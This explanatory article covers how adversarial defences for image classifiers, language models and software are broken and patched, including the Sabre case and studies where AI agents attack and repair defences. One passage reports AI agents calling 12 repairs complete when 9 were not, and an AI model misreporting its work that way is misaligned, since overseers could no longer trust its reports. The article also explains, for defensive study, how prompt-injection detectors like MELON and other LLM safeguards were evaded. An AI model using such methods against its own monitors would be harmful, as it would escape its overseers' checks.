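# Restoring security after an adversarial defence has been broken

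## What counts as a broken defence and as a restored one

An *adversarial defence* is a measure meant to protect a machine-learning system, or data exposed to one, from deliberate attack. A *break* is a demonstration that an attack defeats the defence under the conditions in which the defence's makers claimed it would work. The makers usually respond by changing the defence, and this change is called a *patch* or repair.

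Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers regularly break defences from the leading conferences, and that variants of simple, well-known attacks are enough. A patch should at least stop the attack that prompted it, but it is harder to find out whether it stops any others.

### Adversarial examples and their relatives

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows the basic problem with a very small classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s. The classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the products, and labels the image "3" or "7" depending on which side of a threshold the total falls. Its error rate on ordinary test images was 1.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues then raised or lowered the brightness of every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, choosing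 for each pixel the direction that pushed the total towards the wrong answer. The error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read the altered digits easily.

An input that someone has altered in this way is an *adversarial example*. If the image has *n* pixels, the weights have an average size of *m*, and each pixel moves by ε, then the total moves by ε × *m* × *n*. This change grows with the number of pixels, so in a large image, many changes too small to notice add up to a large change in the answer. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the best-known illustration, in which an unnoticeable change makes a classifier label a panda "gibbon".

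Goodfellow and colleagues also tried an early repair, adversarial training, which adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data. On a larger digit classifier, the error rate under the same kind of attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs it still labels correctly while under attack, therefore rose from 10.6% to 82.1%. Language model researchers more often report the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Both measures describe how one defence performs against one attack, so neither can be interpreted without knowing which attack was used.

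Text can fool a language model much as altered pixels fool a classifier. A *jailbreak* is an input, written by the model's own user, that gets the model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes two ways to write jailbreaks by hand. The attacker can use the model's tendency to follow instructions to override its safety training, for instance through role-play, or can put the request in a form that the safety training didn't cover, such as an encoding or a less common language.

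*Prompt injection* is text that makes a language model ignore the instructions its operator gave it. It is possible because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The attacker is often a third party who plants the text in a web page or an email, and the victim is the user whose assistant reads it. Such an email might get the assistant to forward private messages to a stranger.

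A *protective perturbation* is a set of small changes that an artist makes to a picture before publishing it, to stop models from learning from it or copying it. The threat is usually *style mimicry*, in which someone trains an image generator on an artist's works so that it produces new images in that artist's style. This reverses the usual roles, since the defender perturbs the image and the attacker wants the model to work properly. The attacker's main method is *purification*, which means processing the file to remove the perturbation. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* that ordinary tools such as image upscalers are enough to do this.

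### Why a test with old attacks is not enough

An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it targets. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add two conditions that matter for patches. The attacker must build the attack after the defence is completely specified, and if the defence then changes, an attack counts as adaptive only if it takes account of the new version. They compare this last attack to scoring a model on held-out test data.

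The main problem with re-running the old attack is that the makers of the patch already knew about it when they wrote the patch. The attack is like part of their training data. Its failure shows that they did what they set out to do, but it provides very little evidence about attacks they had not seen.

Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, shows how misleading a result of this kind can be. Attackers normally find adversarial examples by following the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. The encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros), and because these change in jumps, they provide no useful gradient. The defence's designers wrote their own attack for the encoded images, trained the classifier against it, and measured a robust accuracy of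 80%. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure, but when they used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the gradient, accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without any encoding scored about 50% in the same setting, so the encoding had weakened the classifier despite the large improvement measured in the designers' own test.

Accuracy had fallen to 67% on adversarial images that the makers built for a different model and reused, but only to 80% under their supposedly better-informed attack. This had been a warning sign, because an attacker who knows less should not do better.

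Language-model defences have the same problem. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve of them with methods adapted to each, including automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with over 500 human participants. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence, MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist prompt injection, let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed public test set and 96% of those from an adapted search. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap for MetaSecAlign and other defences with low attack success rates on fixed tests, with rates of up to 50.0% under adaptive attack. That figure comes from a subset of 40 vulnerable cases per model, so it is not a general rate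 either. All of these results are for defences as first published, not patches. The same reasoning applies to patches, which are also tuned to known attacks, but the percentages may differ.

A defence can pass an adaptive evaluation by its makers and still be broken. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences, almost all of which had passed such an evaluation. A common fault was that the makers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. In all but one case, where nobody replied, the makers acknowledged that the new attacks worked. People testing a patch are probably even more tempted to reuse an old attack, because they already have one that worked on the previous version.

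Even a good adaptive test can prove only that a defence is broken, not that it is sound, since an attack may fail because the attacker was not good enough. Nasr and colleagues therefore hold that the strongest experimental support for a defence is a serious attempt to break it that fails.

Whether a defence counts as broken also depends on what its makers claimed. A usable claim states how accurate the model will remain under a *threat model*, which specifies what the attacker may know and do, including how much they can change an input and what access they have. Some of Athalye and colleagues' attacks succeeded against the best adversarially trained classifier of the time, but they did not count it as broken because it was at least as robust as its makers had claimed. A broken defence can still provide some robustness. Tramèr and colleagues say they were trying only to show that the original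 accuracy figures were too high, not to reduce accuracy to zero, though most of the thirteen defences they examined turned out to add no robustness at all.

### Four tests of restoration

A patch should meet the criteria below before anyone says that it has restored security. Their order follows no published standard, and runs from those that are easiest to show to those that defence makers most often leave out of their tests.

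1. *The original attack fails.* The attack that broke the old version, unchanged, does not work on the new one.
2. *Its variants fail.* Someone rewords the attack, changes its settings or swaps one component for another, knowing nothing about the patch, and still gets nowhere.
3. *An attacker who has studied the patch fails.* This person knows what the makers changed and builds an attack around it.
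4. *Material released under the old version is safe.* Whatever people published or handed over while relying on the old version has protection against the attack that broke it.

Glaze, a tool that artists use against style mimicry, illustrates a claim at the first level. Hönig and colleagues write that its makers responded to their paper with a version 2.1 that protects against the specific attacks in it. The same paper gives an example of a variant. Mist, another tool for artists, had done well when its makers tested it against a purification method that relies on an image-generating model, but they had used an outdated, low-resolution model. The method worked significantly better with a more recent one.

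The difference between the second and third tests can sometimes be measured. MELON, one of the twelve defences tested by Nasr and colleagues, looks for prompt injections by running a language model twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless summarising task in its place. If the model takes the same actions both times, the request cannot have caused them, and MELON raises an alarm. An automated search with no explicit knowledge of this method succeeded 76% of the time, because it happened to find texts that took effect only in the first run. When the researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of the method, the search soon found texts designed to have no effect in the second run, and success rose to 95%. In this case, the second test had already exposed most of the weakness. When a patch blocks a whole family of variants, the third test may be the only one that reveals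 a weakness.

An attacker who has studied the patch can still use the old attack, so a defence that really passes the third test also passes the first two. The fourth test is independent of the others, because a patch could perfectly protect every picture released from today onwards without protecting one that an artist released last year.

A patch that only makes an attack slower or more expensive deserves credit for that, but the defence should not yet be called restored. Some will find the third test too strict, because most attackers are not researchers with a computing cluster, and such a patch may be all that a given user needs. Vassilev and colleagues make a related point in favour of adversarial testing, which can make an attack take more effort than would-be attackers are able or willing to spend. Nasr and colleagues grant that easily bypassed filters still stop opportunists. But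 Athalye and colleagues argue that robustness has not increased if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one, and that seems right for anything an attacker can automate. Added difficulty protects users only while it lasts, and once a skilled person has packaged an attack as a tool, others can use it with almost no effort.

A hypothetical example shows how the tests can give different results. An artist has published 200 pictures using a tool that protects them against style mimicry. A new attack strips the protection from 120 of them (60%). The tool's makers issue a patch, and the artist publishes 200 new pictures under the patched version. The same attack succeeds on only 4 of these (2%). Then somebody studies the patch and adjusts the attack, which now succeeds on 50 of them (25%).

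The makers could truthfully announce that they had cut the success rate by 97%. Against the adapted attack the cut is 58%, and even that may overstate the patch's effect, because 25% is only the best rate one attacker has achieved so far. The success rate also doesn't translate directly into harm. Hönig and colleagues trained their imitations on 18 pictures per artist, so four stripped pictures would be far too few and 50 would be plenty, provided the forger can tell which ones were stripped. The patch does nothing for the first 200 pictures, and the original attack still works on 120 of them.

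The same percentages would mean something different again for a language model, because an attacker can retry. If attempts were independent (real ones seldom are), an attacker with ten tries would succeed at least once about 18% of the time at a 2% success rate per try, and about 94% of the time at 25%.

### Where the defence sits

Who can repair a defence after a break depends on where it is.

| Place | Example | Who can change it | What becomes of the old version |
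|---|---|---|---|
| On the provider's server | A filter in front of a hosted language model | The provider, for all users at once | It goes out of use when the provider replaces it |
| On the user's device | A protection program that an artist downloads | The maker writes the update; each user has to install it | It keeps running wherever nobody has updated, and attackers can keep a copy |
| Inside a published file | A protective perturbation in a picture | The publisher, for copies still under the publisher's control; nobody, for the rest | It stays in every copy that someone else has saved |

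A *hosted model* runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can watch what users send. Vassilev and colleagues list monitoring among the available measures because it lets the provider notice a successful attack and fix the weakness behind it. They also warn that an evaluation captures a particular moment, and suggest that testing continue after release. Hosting helps the provider respond quickly once a defence is broken, but it doesn't make the defence hard to break in the first place. Model Armor, a proprietary Google filter, was among the defences that Nasr and colleagues got past more than 90% of the time.

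A program on the user's device gives its maker less control. Even if the maker publishes an update within hours of a break, many people may still be running the old version months later. An attacker can also install the program and experiment with it in private. Hönig and colleagues, for example, could not get Glaze's source code, so they downloaded the Windows application and ran pictures through it.

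Glaze also shows the need to distinguish a program from what it produces. The program on the artist's computer can change, but the artist cannot alter the protection in a picture that someone has already downloaded. This gives the attacker a *second-mover advantage*, the benefit of choosing an attack after the defender has committed to a defence that can no longer change. The artist has to guess, when publishing the picture, every method that anyone might later use on it, while a person who saved the file can wait until one works.

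## Why repaired image-classifier defences were broken again

Researchers have spent more than a decade defending image classifiers against adversarial examples. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They name *gradient masking* among the most common reasons for mistaken claims of robustness. A defence masks gradients when it stops the usual search from finding adversarial examples without removing them. A repair to a broken defence can also mask gradients, and its makers will then see a large improvement in their own tests.

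### How gradient masking works

An attacker with full access to a classifier usually starts from an image that it labels correctly. The attacker also needs a *loss*, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. Tramèr and colleagues describe the most widely used search, which repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel.
2. Move the pixels a small distance in the direction that raises the loss.
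3. If the image is now further from the original than the threat model allows, pull it back to the limit.

Each round computes *x*ᵢ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ᵢ + α · normalize(∇*L*(*x*ᵢ, *y*))), where *x*ᵢ is the image after *i* rounds, *y* is the correct label, *L* is the loss, α is the step size and Proj brings the result back within the limit on changes to the image. An attack may run for 1,000 rounds. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on handwritten 3s and 7s used a single round of this procedure. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, researchers usually let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the usual limit is 8/255, or about 0.03.

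The attacker's search works only if a small change to the image produces a small, informative change in the loss. For example, a toy classifier for one-pixel images might answer "3" if the brightness is below 0.5 and "7" otherwise, becoming steadily less sure of "3" as the pixel gets brighter. The pixel starts at 0.42, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.1. The gradient points towards brighter values, so the attacker raises the pixel to 0.52 and the answer changes to "7".

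Now suppose the maker adds a step that rounds the brightness to one decimal place before the classifier receives it. At 0.42 the classifier gets 0.4, and it still gets 0.4 if the pixel moves to 0.41 or 0.43. The gradient is zero, so an attack that follows it never leaves the starting point, and the maker records a perfect score. But the altered image from the previous paragraph is still an adversarial example, because 0.52 rounds to 0.5 and the classifier still answers "7".

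An attacker can get the directions back in several ways. One is to pretend that the rounding step leaves the pixel unchanged, but only while computing the gradient. Researchers call this BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). The smooth approximation that defeated thermometer encoding was an example. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. If no gradient is usable, the attacker can estimate the slope by trial and error.

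Tramèr and colleagues broke a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which signals are kept and make the output jump, so they estimated a smoothed slope from 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image. The attack ran for 100 rounds and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.0% to 0.16%.

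### Sabre: four releases and four breaks

Sabre is the most clearly documented case of a defence that its makers kept repairing. Diallo and Patras (2024) presented it in *Sabre* at IEEE S&P, a top computer-security conference. It filters and reconstructs each image before classification to remove adversarial noise. Nicholas Carlini, who has broken more than thirty published defences, broke every release. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) gives the technical account, and he recounts the exchange in a blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024).

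Two of the paper's results were suspicious before anybody ran an attack. The paper claimed over 60% accuracy on MNIST against an attacker who could change each pixel by 0.5. Every pixel lies between 0 and 1, so this attacker can turn every image the same solid grey. With ten digits to choose from, no classifier can get more than about 10% of such images right. The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%). Diallo and Patras attributed this to Sabre removing noise from the images. Carlini replied that, in that case, leaving the images unchanged would be a stronger attack than the ones in the paper.

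In Sabre's original release, the test code wrongly applied BPDA to the filtering step, so the attack followed an approximate gradient when the real one would have worked better. Carlini changed one line to make the attack use the real gradient, and robust accuracy fell to 0%.

Diallo and Patras replied that their public code had been incomplete, and released a first revision. It contained a component, not described in the paper, that rounds pixel values before passing the image on. The code sets the rounding precision according to the expected size of the adversarial change. At the usual MNIST limit of 0.3, this means rounding to whole numbers, which binarises the image by making every pixel either 0 or 1.

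This time the test code had the opposite fault. It differentiated directly through the rounding step, where it needed BPDA, so the attack got the same poor directions as in the toy example above. Carlini again changed one line, and his attack then succeeded on 21% of MNIST images.

That result is much better than 0% robust accuracy, but binarisation alone let through only 13% of attacks, so the rest of Sabre made the outcome worse. The patch did protect MNIST digits, but it relied on their pixels being mostly pure black or pure white. If an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, binarisation rounds it back to 0. Photographs contain many intermediate values, which an attacker can push across a rounding boundary with a much smaller change.

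When Carlini sent Diallo and Patras the new attack, they said that the repair needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. By Carlini's account, he emailed them six times in six weeks for the details and asked the conference's program chairs to help, but did not get them. He published on 6 May 2024. Three weeks later, Diallo and Patras supplied code for this second revision, with some 300 lines of changes that the paper again did not document. Carlini disabled one line while computing the attack, and robust accuracy fell back to 0%.

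A fourth release of the defence did hardly better, with a robust accuracy of 4% under Carlini's attack. Carlini last revised his paper on 1 July 2024, eight weeks after the first version.

The authors' explanation comes here through Carlini, their critic. They said that the first public release was not the complete code, which is plausible, and Carlini agrees that research code often picks up bugs when somebody cleans it up for release. The authors also said that they left the extra component out of the paper because it was not fundamental to the method and a conference paper has little space. This is harder to accept, because robust accuracy was 0% without the component. If the private code did include rounding all along, the original experiments may have avoided the first bug but been affected by the second.

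In the original release and the first revision, a genuine mistake in the test made the defence appear to work, so it would be wrong to conclude that the makers were hiding something. The problem with the repairs was that each one changed both the defence and the test. A high score on the new test could then come from a stronger defence or a weaker attack, and with Sabre it came mostly from a weaker attack.

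Sabre's makers could also have learned from an earlier break. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* points out that Sabre resembles ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented in 2020. ME-Net discards pixels at random, reconstructs the image from the rest, and trains the classifier on the reconstructions. Its makers had used BPDA to get a gradient through the reconstruction, but had not averaged over the random choice of pixels. When Tramèr and colleagues did both, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 15%. Removing the reconstruction step did not lower it further, so the classifier itself had apparently learned some robustness, whereas Sabre kept almost none.

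### Why serious attempts at testing still failed

The thirteen defences of 2020 failed in a similar way to Sabre with far fewer bugs, which suggests that Sabre was not just an unlucky case of bad code. Carlini (2020) writes in the blog post *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that only three of the thirteen papers had not tried an adaptive attack. This was a big improvement on earlier years. He was worried because the defences often included something that made the gradient hard to follow, just as earlier ones had, even though the papers argued at length that they did not.

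Some defences failed when standard attacks were simply run with better settings. One defence trained several models to make different predictions, on the theory that a single altered image would not fool them all. Its makers ran standard attacks for only ten rounds with small steps, and measured 48% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues made the steps three times as large, and accuracy fell to 26%. With 250 rounds it fell to 10%, and with three attempts per image to 7%. A newer attack reduced it to 0%. The makers could hardly have been expected to use that attack, which did not exist when they published, but they could have run the standard attacks for longer.

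In other cases the original attack used the wrong loss. The Max-Mahalanobis defence trains the classifier with an unusual loss, but its makers attacked it with the ordinary one. Accuracy fell below 0.5% when attackers used the defence's own loss. One of the ensemble defences, which uses error-correcting codes, had reported nearly 40% accuracy at a pixel change of 0.5, the same kind of impossible figure that later appeared in the Sabre paper.

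Carlini suggests that incentives are a major reason repaired defences were broken again. Someone who has worked on a defence for six months gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences seldom accept negative results. He also says that each big machine-learning conference was receiving fifty to a hundred defence papers, so some inevitably went to reviewers with no experience of testing defences.

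Tramèr and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty in an informal theorem, which states that for any attack, someone can build a defence that blocks it but is still not robust. Anyone who adjusts a patch until the published attack fails risks building such a defence. *Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense* describes a more recent family of such defences, which give the classifier an extra "none of the above" answer for suspicious inputs. The paper works out how seven well-known attacks on image classifiers and one on text classifiers fail against the extra answer, adapts the attacks to overcome this, and finds that adding the extra answer is not enough on its own.

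### Adversarial training, the repair that lasted

Adversarial training has a much better record. In the version that became standard, the trainer searches over many rounds for images that fool the current model, trains the model on them, and then attacks the updated model again. This repetition keeps the model from learning to resist only earlier attacks.

Athalye and colleagues found the best adversarially trained classifier of 2018 to be as robust as its developers had claimed. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues used adversarial training as a baseline for judging defences that tried to improve on it. One of these, Mixup Inference, blends each image with random others before classifying it. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 57%, which fell to 43.9% under an attack adapted to the defence. Adversarial training alone scored 42.5%, so Mixup Inference added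 only 1.4 percentage points.

Adding adversarial training to a defence does not guarantee robustness, however. The k-Winners-Take-All model whose accuracy fell to 0.16% under attack had also been adversarially trained. ME-Net combined with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues think this was because the attack used in both training and testing was too weak to find strong adversarial examples. Another defence, which trained a separate detector for each class, had a reported accuracy of 55% under attack, but a better-aimed attack reduced this to 37%, slightly below the figure for ordinary adversarial training.

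Researchers have continued to re-test such models with standard tools, the best known of which is AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), researchers have run it on more than 50 models, and it is the standard test for the RobustBench ranking of robust classifiers. Tests can also overestimate robustness for subtler reasons than a masked gradient. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites work on "imbalanced gradients", where one part of the attacker's loss outweighs another and pulls the search in a poor direction. So the reported robustness of adversarially trained models may still fall a little, even if the method remains effective.

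The method's claim has held up, but it is modest. An accuracy of 42.5% means that the attacker still succeeds on more than half of the images, even when limited to changes that people barely notice. Whatever guarantee the method offers covers only the kind of change used in training, and running repeated attacks during training takes a lot of computation.

Two features seem to explain why adversarial training lasted when the other defences did not. First, it changes the classifier itself rather than adding a step in front of it, so the gradient normally remains usable and an ordinary attack tests the whole defence. Second, its makers must attack the model repeatedly to build it. A filter or rounding step needs no attack until the evaluation, when its makers have good reason to hope the attack fails.

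### How much of the breaking can language models do?

If each patch needs a new, specially designed attack, the effort of designing one matters a great deal. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues insisted that no automated tool could do this work comprehensively. AutoAttack had been tried on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and on two of these it only partly succeeded, while their own attacks broke the defence completely. It could not be applied directly to defences that detect and reject adversarial images.

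Five years later two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, worked with three other researchers to build AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that tests whether language models can break defences. It uses agents, which are language models that can write and run code. Each agent receives the implementation of a defence and 1,000 images to alter. Carlini and colleagues started from about 612,000 papers and ended with 51 working implementations from 46 of them, because most of the code they tried would no longer run. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent breaks a defence if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original value.

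In the March 2025 version, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 21% of the real ones. The researchers split the work into stages. Of 51 defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run in a usable form and obtained a gradient for 22. A one-round attack worked on 13, and the full attack on 11. When a defence masked its gradients so that they existed but gave no useful direction, the agent never found the right fix. Giving it the published paper that had broken the defence did not help much.

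Carlini and colleagues report higher scores in the final version, published in July 2025. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and a combination of agents broke 37%, compared with 87% of the exercises. Probably no one could break every defence, since the set includes adversarially trained models that may really be robust. The agents in the March version reduced the accuracy of three of these (TRADES, AWP and MART) from between 85% and 88% to about 60%, but no further. The failure of such weak agents is little evidence of robustness, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

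The benchmark also includes three versions of Sabre. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced the original's accuracy from 99.8% to 3.1%, and V3's from 87.9% to 18.6%. Against V2, the only attack with a recorded result left accuracy at 99.2%. Anyone relying on these agents to check the repairs would have caught two bad versions and passed a third. The researchers warn against treating a result on a single defence as conclusive, since they may have run some defences with poor settings.

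An agent's success is therefore useful evidence against a patch, but its failure is very weak evidence that the patch works. Still, an attempt cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the March 2025 tests, so there is little reason to skip it. The models in those tests are now more than a year old, and current ones would probably score higher.

*Claudini* (2026) is the closest to a successor, although it concerns language models and not image classifiers. Its agent designs new attack algorithms, tests them and builds on the results without human help. The resulting attacks on a model that screens requests for dangerous content succeeded for up to 80% of requests the agent had not seen during development, compared with at most 50% for existing algorithms. Algorithms the agent had developed on unrelated models also worked against MetaSecAlign, the defence against prompt injection discussed earlier.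 The paper proposes such automated research as the minimum standard for testing any defence. That minimum seems reasonable, given how often human testers have done less.

### Telling a removed weakness from a hidden one

A patch removes a weakness if it reduces the number of altered images, within the agreed limit, that fool the classifier. If those images still exist but the test doesn't find them, the patch has only hidden the weakness. Nobody can list all the images, but an attacker can make them easier to find by switching off the new component or replacing it with a smooth approximation during the search, then testing the results on the complete patched model. If they still fool it, the component was only hindering the search. This is roughly what happened to Sabre three times.

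Some tests have a known correct result, so any other result means the attack is faulty. For example, accuracy on ten classes cannot exceed about 10% when the attacker may turn every image grey, and an attacker with no limit should always succeed. Tramèr and colleagues suspected an error in the evaluation of a speech-recognition defence because an unlimited attack did not always succeed. After correcting several details, they raised the attack's success rate to 100% with only small changes to the recordings. These checks take a few minutes and would have stopped the original Sabre evaluation.

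They might not have stopped its first revision, which gave the digits some real protection. Stopping it would have required comparing the revision with the simplest part of the patch on its own. When a patch is added to an adversarially trained classifier, the equivalent test is to compare the classifier with and without the patch, using the strongest attack on each version. By that measure, Mixup Inference gains 1.4 percentage points, while its makers' own test had suggested about 14.

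## How software patches fare against an attacker who can read them

Public databases list many thousands of repaired software flaws, so researchers can count how often repairs fail instead of following a single defence, such as Sabre, through its releases. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its makers meant to prevent. An *exploit* is an input or piece of code that uses the flaw, and a *proof of concept* is an exploit written to show that the flaw is real. Known vulnerabilities usually get an entry in a public catalogue, the CVE List, and often an advisory listing which versions are vulnerable and which are patched.

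Open-source projects publish their code and every change to it, so an attacker can read the patch itself. This is seldom possible with a filter that runs on a company's server.

### When the known attack still works

The simplest check of a software patch is to run the old exploit on the new version. In *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) did this for packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. They collected 1,616 advisories and paired each with a proof-of-concept exploit, using a language model to write one if nobody had published one. They found a patched version for 947. The exploit failed on 812 of these versions and still worked on 94. The other 41 would not install or were no longer available.

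About one in ten of the patches they could test therefore didn't stop the attack. Some of these failures may have happened because the advisory listed a version released before the real fix, rather than because the patch was badly written. Afonso and colleagues re-ran the 94 exploits on the latest release of each package, and only two packages were still vulnerable. These two had more than 980,000 and 500,000 downloads a week, and every advisory about them listed the latest release as safe. A wrong version number doesn't harm people who always install the newest release, but it leaves anyone who upgrades only to the listed version exposed.

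### When a variant works

Each of the 812 successful patches passed a test with only one exploit, which is weak evidence that it would stop variants. A patch for plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives, blocked the reported attack but not a variant. The flaw let a malicious archive write files outside the destination folder. In 2016 the maintainers added a check that each file's full path began with the path of that folder. The check compared characters, not whole folder names, so it also accepted a neighbouring folder whose longer name began the same way. The maintainers corrected the comparison in 2025, more than nine years later.

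*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) looked for such gaps in the official fixes for 101 known vulnerabilities in Java and C/C++ programs. For 40 of the vulnerabilities, the researchers could write at least one attack that worked both before and after the fix. Of the 23 gaps whose later history they could trace, maintainers had closed 14, typically about two years after the original fix, and 9 were still open in August 2026. Some of the open gaps may be harmless, because an attacker may have no way to reach the affected code.

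Afonso and colleagues found a related pattern in Node.js packages. In 2026, 45% of advisories concerned a type of flaw that the maintainers had already patched in the same package, compared with at most 10% in any year up to 2024. One AI agent program, OpenClaw, contributed many of these, but the share is still 34% without it. A repeated type of flaw is weaker evidence of a failed patch, since the new flaw may be in different code.

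Patches written by AI have the same weakness. Iranmanesh and colleagues built a system, P2Patch, in which two AI agents work against each other:

1. The attacking agent writes an exploit for a reported vulnerability.
2. The patching agent changes the program until the exploit fails.
3. The attacking agent reads the patch and looks for another exploit of the same vulnerability.
4. If it finds one, the patching agent must block that too, and the search starts again, for up to four rounds.

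A separate program runs the exploits, so neither agent can declare its own success. In 41 of 101 runs, the attacking agent found a working exploit after the patch had passed its original test. Some of these may have been the old exploit in another form, since the system rejected only exact repeats, so 41% is an upper bound on how often the agent found a different attack. This makes little difference to users of the patched software, who are still vulnerable in either case.

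Later patches were no harder to beat. The attacking agent succeeded in 41% of first rounds, 37% of second rounds, 53% of third rounds and 50% of fourth rounds, though only 15 runs reached the third round and 8 the fourth. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both attacker and defender in these runs. With three models from other developers, the share of runs with a bypass ranged from 31% to 47%.

### Using the attacks to improve the patch

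P2Patch is also a possible remedy, because each new version of the patch must block the attacks that succeeded against earlier versions. Iranmanesh and colleagues scored the final patches with attacks that neither agent had seen. This avoids the problem with the Sabre repairs, whose makers changed the defence and its test together. The table gives the average share of unseen attacks that the patches blocked, counting a program without an accepted repair as zero.

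| How the AI wrote the patch | Attacks that the official fix blocks | Attacks that the official fix leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| From a description of the flaw, in one pass | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| With one working exploit to block | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| With repeated attacks on the patch | 84.7% | 62.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the repeated attacks, not from the first exploit, and rounds after the second added little. The average cost rose from $0.45 to $2.09 per vulnerability. That seems a reasonable price for a security patch, but only 17 of the 101 programs did better than with the single-pass method on attacks that the official fix blocks, while 3 did worse and 81 scored the same.

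One of the three shows how knowing an attack can make a repair worse. The patching agent concentrated on the exploit it had been shown, and its patch blocked only one of five unseen attacks. The agent that had seen no exploit wrote a broader patch that blocked four. The attacking agent found no second exploit in this case, so the system did not detect that the first patch was too narrow.

Iranmanesh and colleagues also re-ran an earlier repair system, LoopRepair, which accepts a patch once it stops a single crashing input. Of the 29 accepted patches they could score, 10 blocked every unseen attack that the official fix blocks, and 13 blocked none. LoopRepair competes with their own system, but both used the same AI model and faced the same attacks.

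### When both sides keep working

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) reports a far more lopsided result. Its agents worked on five software environments, four with flaws the researchers had investigated and one with a flaw they had constructed. None of the flaws had a public fix that the agents could look up. The researchers ran repeated rounds with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Their main analysis covers the 117 rounds in which the defending agent moved first and submitted a change to the code. The attacking agent could read that change, and the defending agent could see the attacker's exploits.

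The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds, but a win did not require a successful attack. The defender won only if the changed program compiled, still did its normal work and resisted attack, so a patch that closed the flaw but broke an ordinary feature counted as a loss. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds in detail, so the number of real bypasses is unknown. In one of the five, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked, but the attacker then read the patch and a later attack succeeded.

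Many of the other losing patches may never have worked. When seven AI systems wrote repairs in separate tests without this exchange of moves, the average repair score was zero in two of the five environments and 0.083 out of 1 in a third. These three environments accounted for 47 of the 117 rounds.

The 117 rounds were also not independent. Both agents continued their sessions from one round to the next, and the software kept its earlier changes. An attacker could therefore reuse what it had learned about a flaw, and a defender that had misunderstood the flaw could submit one bad patch after another. Ten bad patches based on the same mistake would count as ten attacker wins. A single environment also supplied 49 of the rounds and both of the defender's wins. The attacker's 98% win rate is therefore not the probability that an attacker will defeat a new patch.

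Another count in the same study is more relevant to users because it includes only working exploits. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 periods between code changes in which the original exploit no longer worked. In 92 of them (18%), at least one other exploit worked. These periods are not independent either, and some involve unfinished repairs that the defender might have improved before submitting.

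Repairs score much higher when they are tested only against the known attack. In one such test, a repair had only to compile and stop the original exploit's visible effects, and three AI systems achieved this for 57% to 85% of 209 publicly known flaws. The stricter test used different flaws and models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the test alone. The agents' own reports were also a poor substitute for testing. Agents described 12 of their repairs to the nonpublic flaws as complete, but 9 of those received less than full marks.

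### What a public patch gives away

A patch can also help an attacker who knew nothing about the vulnerability. Open-source developers record each change as a *commit*, which shows the old and new lines of code with a short message. When the developers of dirty-json, a JavaScript package, repaired a text-matching rule, they titled the commit "(probably) fixed REDOS issues". ReDoS is an attack in which a specially built input makes such a rule run for an extremely long time. Anyone reading the commit could see the type of attack and the line it affected, and that line was still in every copy that had not been updated.

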